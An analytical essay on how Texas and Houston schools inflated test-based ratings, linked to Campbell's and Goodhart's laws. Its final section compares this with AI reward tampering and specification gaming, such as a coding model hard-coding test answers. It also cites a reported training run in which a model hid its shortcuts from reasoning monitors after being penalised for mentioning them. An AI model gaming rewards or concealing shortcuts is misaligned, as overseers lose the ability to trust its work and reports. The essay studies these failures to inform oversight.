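High schools' ratings depended on the TAAS exam that students took in tenth grade and had to pass to graduate. A school that made its weakest ninth-graders repeat the year kept them out of the next round of testing, and some of them would drop out before taking the exam. This had the same effect on the pass rate as exempting them.

In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* (2000), Walt Haney argued that Texas schools were holding students back on a large scale to raise their test scores. About a quarter of Black and Hispanic ninth-graders repeated the year in 1996–97, compared with a tenth of white students, according to state figures. Haney had been an expert witness for the Mexican American Legal Defense and Education Fund in a failed lawsuit against the graduation test, and disclosed this prominently. The judge had found too little evidence that schools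 held students back for this purpose.

The dispute was about how much of the rise in scores came from students not being counted in the results. Across Texas, the share of tenth-graders who passed all three exams rose from 52 per cent in 1994 to 72 per cent in 1998. Haney attributed at most 5 of these 20 points to students who had dropped out or were repeating a year, and another 2 to growth in special education, whose students did not count towards the published rate. By this estimate, most of the gain had some other cause. A few months earlier, Haney had guessed to a reporter that missing students explained at least half of it.

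In *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*, Toenjes and Dworkin (2002) used Haney's data to argue that even 7 points was too many. They divided the number of eleventh-graders each fall by the number of sixth-graders five years earlier. This ratio would have fallen if schools had been losing or holding back more students, but it rose from 0.811 in 1994 to 0.834 in 1998. More weak students were apparently reaching the test, which would have lowered the pass rate by about 2 points and cancelled out the effect of special education.

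Toenjes and Dworkin have the better argument on the statewide trend, because Haney had reported only how much the ratio varied during the 1990s, not whether it rose or fell. But their calculation counts a student who skips tenth grade and reappears in eleventh as having taken the test, and it does the same for a newcomer from another state. Holding students back at a steady rate would also inflate pass rates every year without making them rise, and a statewide ratio could hide what happened in one district.

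Carnoy and colleagues questioned whether TAAS was the cause. The share of Black and Hispanic students repeating ninth grade had been rising since the early 1980s, well before the tenth-grade exam began in 1990–91. If state policy was behind the increase, they thought the 1984 reforms were a more likely cause. They found little relationship between high schools' TAAS scores and dropout rates, and the slight relationship they did find was between higher scores and lower dropout rates.

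In Brazos City, Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond found stronger signs of the practice. Twenty-six per cent of the students who entered ninth grade in 1997 had to repeat it, and by 2001 the rate had risen to 31 per cent. Only 209 of the 3,489 repeaters in the 1997 group ever passed all three exams in the regular spring sessions. In 2002 the district reported that 79 per cent of its sophomores were passing. But for each exam, about 40 per cent of all the students who entered in 1997 never took it in the district, and no more than 40 per cent ever passed it. Some of the missing students had moved away and may have passed elsewhere.

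The study also compared year-to-year changes in 24 high schools and found that tenth-grade scores and school ratings tended to rise when more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from the records. Some students skipped from ninth grade to twelfth and so missed the tenth-grade exam when it would have counted for the school.

In interviews, staff described these as deliberate strategies. One principal recalled hearing secretaries at the district's headquarters ask why anyone was making a fuss about schools that cheated, since "everybody cheats". The interviews make intent more plausible than the statistics alone, but they covered only seven high schools, which the researchers chose partly because many of their ninth-graders repeated the year or left. The study is also not independent of the work of McNeil and colleagues, which used the same district data.

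Some students repeated a year without being part of any scheme to raise scores. In 1998 Houston's board stopped schools from promoting younger students who did not meet its standards, and defended the policy on educational grounds. The share of third-graders repeating the year then doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent. Whatever the board's intentions, an extra year of school before the fourth-grade test would tend to raise scores on it.

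### Cheating in elementary schools

Wesley Elementary, in the poor neighbourhood of Acres Homes, was perhaps the most famous school in Houston. Bush visited it while running for governor in 1994, and Oprah Winfrey featured it on television. Its principal, Thaddeus Lott, credited its high scores to a strict, scripted curriculum. Paige later put Lott in charge of Wesley, two other elementary schools and the middle school that all three fed into.

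In December 2004 the Dallas Morning News published evidence of cheating at the three elementary schools. In *Celebrated school accused of cheating*, Benton and Hacker reported that the schools' fifth-graders had together scored in the top 10 per cent of Texas schools in reading in 2003. A year later, at the middle school, the same students scored in the bottom 10 per cent, the largest fall of any school in the state. At Osborne Elementary, one of the three, third-grade reading scores rose from the bottom 15 per cent of the state to the top 5 per cent in one year.

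Donna Garner, who began teaching at Wesley in 2001, described how colleagues gave the test. The class answered one question at a time while the teacher walked around the room. If a student had a wrong answer, the teacher stood behind them until they changed it. Garner's fifth-graders all passed a practice TAAS while she was on maternity leave, but many failed the next one, which they took without help. They told her the other teacher had given them the answers.

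A former Wesley principal, who asked not to be named, also called the scores impossible. Julie Jaramillo, a teacher at Osborne, had similar suspicions about colleagues, but she is Garner's sister, so their accounts are not fully independent. Earlier investigations at Wesley had found no conclusive proof, and Lott had complained that officials were targeting the school because of its success. A weak middle school could explain some of the drop in sixth-grade scores, but not such large swings within the elementary schools.

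Houston's new superintendent, Abelardo Saavedra, agreed that the results were "highly questionable", and the district was already reviewing scores at all its schools. The newspaper had found unusual gaps at nearly 400 of the 7,700 Texas schools it examined, and its reports led to investigations in five districts, including Houston.

Most of the suspicious scores came from 2003 and 2004, after a harder test had replaced TAAS, so they are not evidence of how much cheating contributed to the gains that made Houston famous. Three schools out of about 300 also could not have changed the district's average much. But these schools had been showpieces of the Texas reforms, and visitors had come from other districts to learn how they got their results.

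### Scores since the state takeover

The Texas Education Agency took control of the Houston district in 2023 and has said it will not return control while any school has several years of failing ratings. In August 2026 four elementary schools received an F, which could delay the return, according to ABC13 Houston's *Houston ISD's state takeover timeline could face step back* (2026). That year's scores on the current state test, STAAR, largely followed statewide trends, with Houston's strongest gains in Algebra I and English I, as Seward (2026) reported in *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains*. Because STAAR scores also feed into the ratings, it would take results from a lower-stakes test to show how much of these gains reflects learning.

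## What the case shows about Campbell's law and about optimising a proxy

Donald Campbell stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to tell whether social programmes work. He meant it as a warning to people who, like him, wanted more measurement. He wrote of "pessimistic laws", in the plural, because the law makes two claims. The first is that the more an indicator matters to decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it. The second is that using the indicator this way will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. A school that records a dropout as a transfer corrupts the indicator without changing what happened to the student, whereas a teacher who skips spelling because the state does not test it distorts the process by changing what children learn.

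Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and said his laws applied at least to the United States. He thought the problem might be universal, because production targets in the Soviet Union had similar effects. A nail factory judged by the weight of its output, for example, would make only its largest nails. In Chicago, people trusted the census but not the vote count, although officials took elaborate precautions with the vote and few with the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. Police departments provided an example of both claims. Departments judged by the share of crimes they solved could improve the figure by not recording complaints. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that he had probably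 not committed.

Campbell's example from schools came from Texarkana, where private contractors' pay depended on how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. Paige later defended TAAS with a much milder version of the same argument, saying that the test covered what Texas told its schools to teach. Campbell believed that achievement tests could be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once scores became the goal of teaching, they lost that value and made the teaching worse.

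In 2005 the education researchers Nichols and Berliner applied Campbell's law to school testing across the country in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*. They covered cheating, narrowed curricula, the exclusion of students from tests and the misreporting of dropouts, as in Houston. Johnson (2005), summarising their work for a Texas education newsletter, wrote that they blamed the high-stakes environment for schools that encouraged students to leave and then misreported them. On this reading, Houston supports both of Campbell's claims, since pushing students out distorts schooling and miscoding them corrupts the indicator. The state's education commissioner took the opposite view of cheating at the time, saying confirmed cases usually involved one or two schools.

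A collection of failures can show that corruption takes many forms, but not how often high stakes cause it or that it is inevitable, because schools that respond honestly rarely make the news. In Houston, the unreliable leaver codes and inflated TAAS scores are strong evidence for Campbell's claim that high stakes corrupt the indicator. The evidence for his claim that they also corrupt the process it monitors is weaker. Students did learn more, at least in elementary school mathematics, so the pressure did not simply ruin the teaching.

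### College and earnings

Results that schools could not easily manipulate offer one way to test the second claim. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed 887,713 Texas students who started ninth grade between 1995 and 1999. They linked school records to college enrolment in Texas and to earnings at age 25.

All of these students went to school under the rating system, so Deming and colleagues compared students whose schools were under different amounts of pressure. The TAAS pass rate required for an Acceptable rating rose by five points a year, from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000. A school with an expected pass rate of 35 per cent was safe in 1995, had an even chance of failing in 1997 and was almost certain to fail in 1998. The researchers predicted each school's pass rate from its students' backgrounds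 and eighth-grade scores, and used the rising threshold to estimate its risk of each rating. They then compared students who entered a school in safe years with those who entered the same school in risky years. They counted all students at the first high school they attended, so losing or exempting weak students could not improve a school's results in the study.

The effects depended on which rating was at stake. The table covers students who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

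| Outcome | School at risk of a Low-performing rating | School within reach of a Recognized rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | No clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

These effects are substantial for this group, since only about 10 per cent of the students went to a four-year college and 5 per cent earned a degree. At 25 they made about $14,000 a year on average, so the loss near the higher threshold was about 5 per cent of their pay. In this analysis, students who had passed their eighth-grade exams neither gained nor lost in the long run.

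Deming and colleagues explain the difference by how hard it was for a school to cheat the measure. Until 1999, the scores of students in special education did not count towards the rating. Suppose that in 1998 a school had 100 tenth-graders, 78 of whom would pass, and needed a pass rate of 80 per cent for a Recognized rating. It could reach that by moving three failing students into special education, because 78 of 97 is just over 80 per cent. A school where 30 of 100 students would pass, and which needed 40 per cent to be Acceptable, would have to move 25, so teaching more students to pass was more practical.

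The records fit this explanation. In schools within reach of a Recognized rating, weak students were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly placed in special education by tenth grade, compared with a normal rate of about 2 per cent. They also passed fewer mathematics courses. When the researchers controlled for special education placement, the harm to weak students disappeared. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, students passed more mathematics courses, including advanced ones that TAAS did not cover.

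Models of incentives that Bengt Holmström, Paul Milgrom and George Baker published in the early 1990s give a general account of this. In these models, rewarding a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary times works only if the things people do to raise the measure also advance the goal. Extra algebra lessons met this condition, but moving a student into special education did not.

So Campbell's second claim holds for some Texas schools but not others. But the study compares more pressure with less, so it cannot show whether Texas students would have done better with no ratings. Another limitation is that mathematics pass rates had begun to rise before schools came under threat, although college attendance and earnings had not.

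The results are for the whole state, but the pressure may have helped some of Houston's students too, because Houston's high schools, like the schools at risk of the lowest rating, were large and had many poor and minority students. Deming and colleagues found that mathematics scores were the main obstacle to a better rating in more than 90 per cent of cases, so most schools in the late 1990s had little to gain from hiding dropouts. That may have changed by 2001 and 2002, when pass rates were higher and the state was lowering the maximum dropout rates it allowed.

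### Closing a loophole

In 1999 TEA began to count the TAAS scores of students in special education, who had made up about 14 per cent of Texas students the year before. Disability groups had pressed for the change so that schools would take these students' education seriously, but schools could still exempt them from the test.

*Included To Be Excluded*, a draft economics paper by Choi, compares schools with many special education students to schools with few, before and after the change. For every additional 10 percentage points of students in special education, the share of those students who took the test fell by 7 to 10 points. Schools first exempted the students with the lowest past scores. The scores of those who still took the test went up, but Choi also followed individual students and found that their scores had not improved.

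The same 10-point difference later lowered the students' high school graduation rate by 0.7 points and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points. Choi also found that exemptions followed the district's incentives more closely than the school's, which suggests that district leaders may have been making the decisions. Kimball had made a similar point about the pressure on Houston's principals to report few dropouts.

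TEA banned these exemptions in 2001, but at the same time introduced an alternative test for special education students that did not count towards the ratings. Schools moved their weakest students to the new test, and the number taking TAAS hardly changed. Together, the two studies show schools adapting to each new rule. Schools placed weak students in special education while special education scores did not count, exempted them from testing once the scores counted, and gave them the alternative test once the state banned exemptions.

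Choi's comparison has an advantage over the Houston story because it shows what happened when pressure rose by different amounts in different schools. It also shows that a measure did harm after a well-meant attempt to fix it.

### How much one district can prove

Houston is famous because its figures proved unreliable, and anyone who collects such scandals will find evidence for Campbell's law. There was also no similar district without the ratings to compare with Houston, because the other big Texas cities worked under the same rules and districts in other states differed in too many ways. The case can therefore show how corruption happens much better than it can show how likely it is. Campbell named indicators that seemed relatively immune, including the census and the cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to find out why.

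People who cite the law disagree about what it implies for testing. The education historian Diane Ravitch wrote in her blog post *What Is Campbell's Law* (2012) that the law explains why high-stakes testing leads to cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test. The Fordham Institute, a think tank that supports school accountability, objected to using the law as an argument against testing. It took Campbell to mean that measurement is essential and that people should protect it from manipulation.

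The Fordham reading is right about measurement. Campbell wanted to copy whatever had exposed corruption in the past. In Texarkana an outside evaluator had caught the contractors, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union had kept watch. He also thought that if people close to a programme disagreed with the numbers, evaluators should suspect the numbers until they understood why. Sharpstown's administrators doubted their figure of zero dropouts but reported it anyway.

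But Campbell would have objected to much of what Houston did with its measurements. He thought evaluators should judge policies rather than people, partly because administrators whose careers were at stake would sabotage the evaluation. Houston tied principals' jobs and bonuses to the results. A defence of accountability that quotes his paper also needs to address this objection.

One of Campbell's remedies, using several imperfect indicators, did not work in Texas. He expected it to help, though he noted that another researcher doubted it. By 2002 a Texas school's rating depended on as many as 21 results, but all of them carried high stakes, so each added indicator was another number a school might need to improve. Several indicators are a better safeguard when some of them have no consequences.

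Phelps makes a different objection in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blaming lax test security rather than high stakes for inflated scores. Some of the Texas evidence fits this, since schools gave the tests themselves and TEA had few people to check the dropout data. But weak security only gives people the opportunity to cheat, and they still need a reason. Weak security also cannot explain the special education results, since schools used exemptions that the rules allowed.

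### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is broader than Campbell's, because a measure can fail as a target even when nobody corrupts it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), written partly with AI in mind, distinguishes four ways a measure can fail as a target.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Closest example in Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks luck and error | Choosing one district with large gains as a national model |
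| Extremal | The measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values | No dropouts at a large, poor high school |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | Exemptions, or practice on old test questions |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A falsified leaver code |

The causal variant fits best, because exempting weak readers raises a school's pass rate without improving anyone's reading.

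The regressional variant explains little of the rise in Houston's scores. Suppose that 80 per cent of the variation in schools' scores reflects real differences in learning and the rest is chance. A school that scores 10 points above average would then be expected to be only 8 points above average in learning. Politicians who pick out the most impressive district will overrate it for the same reason, but chance would not make Houston's scores climb for most of a decade.

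The report of zero dropouts was misleading because someone changed the codes, not simply because the rate was so low. It still looks like the extremal variant, because a low rate is usually a good sign and a rate of zero at a school like Sharpstown is a sign of bad records.

That makes Sharpstown adversarial, but the label is too harsh for most of the other schools. The clerks who accepted a vague statement about a GED were not clearly working against the state. The variants also overlap. A principal who exempted weak students to keep a job was both exploiting the measure and bypassing the goal.

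### The comparison with AI

AI developers face a version of TEA's problem. They cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it on a proxy. This is often a reward, a number meant to reflect how well the model did a task. AI researchers seem to have written little about Houston by name, so the comparison has to rest on how the mechanisms work.

A false leaver code resembles reward tampering, in which an AI system changes its reward, or the record the reward is based on, without doing the task better. When someone altered the records at Sharpstown, the school's reported dropout rate fell although no student came back.

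Many of Houston's codes were unverified rather than false in this sense, such as a transfer recorded on a parent's signed statement that nobody checked. Using them was closer to specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. A coding model does this if it is asked to make a program pass a set of tests and writes the expected answers into the program. Tampering calls for better protection of the records, but TEA could have stopped the unverified codes only by changing what counted as a dropout.

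Coaching resembles overfitting to a benchmark, a standard set of questions that developers use to compare AI models. Old TAAS questions ended up in lessons, much as benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data. In both cases, the way to check is to give a different test of the same skill. But a developer can overfit a model by accident, whereas a teacher who drills a class on old test papers knows that the drill is meant to raise scores.

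Exemptions have no good counterpart in a model's behaviour. The nearest equivalent is a developer leaving out the hard questions before reporting a model's score, but then the developer, not the model, is gaming the measure.

A result from Google comes closer to the dropout problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those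 signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google also had a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, in which mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop.

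Texas put a similar penalty on reported dropouts. A school could avoid it by keeping students or by describing their departure differently, which was often easier. The district's instruction to avoid code 99, "whereabouts unknown", discouraged principals from admitting they didn't know where students were, without making the students easier to find. The parallel is not exact, because Google could look for shortcuts in the model's solutions, whereas TEA often had only the code and the form supporting it.

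Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour. Campbell's comparison of the vote and the census supports the same policy. A measure that carries no reward is worth keeping unrewarded, because it can show when a rewarded measure has become misleading. Houston had the Stanford test as such a check, but the district weakened it in 2002 by adding it to its own school ratings.

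The comparison is also limited because Houston's schools employed thousands of people, most of whom presumably wanted children to learn as well as to keep their jobs. Some would not falsify a record whatever the incentive, and others feared prosecution. One of them, Kimball, went to a television station. Developers who want that kind of check on a model have to build it themselves and cannot assume it will work.

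Houston also had no training process. A principal received one rating a year and had to think of a trick, or hear of one from a colleague, before using it. A model in training produces an enormous number of responses, and training strengthens whatever earns reward, so the model can end up exploiting a flaw in the measure that nobody intended to exploit. Developers can then change the reward and train the model again, as Google's comparison run shows, but a student whom a Houston school wrote off in 2001 did not get to repeat high school under better rules.
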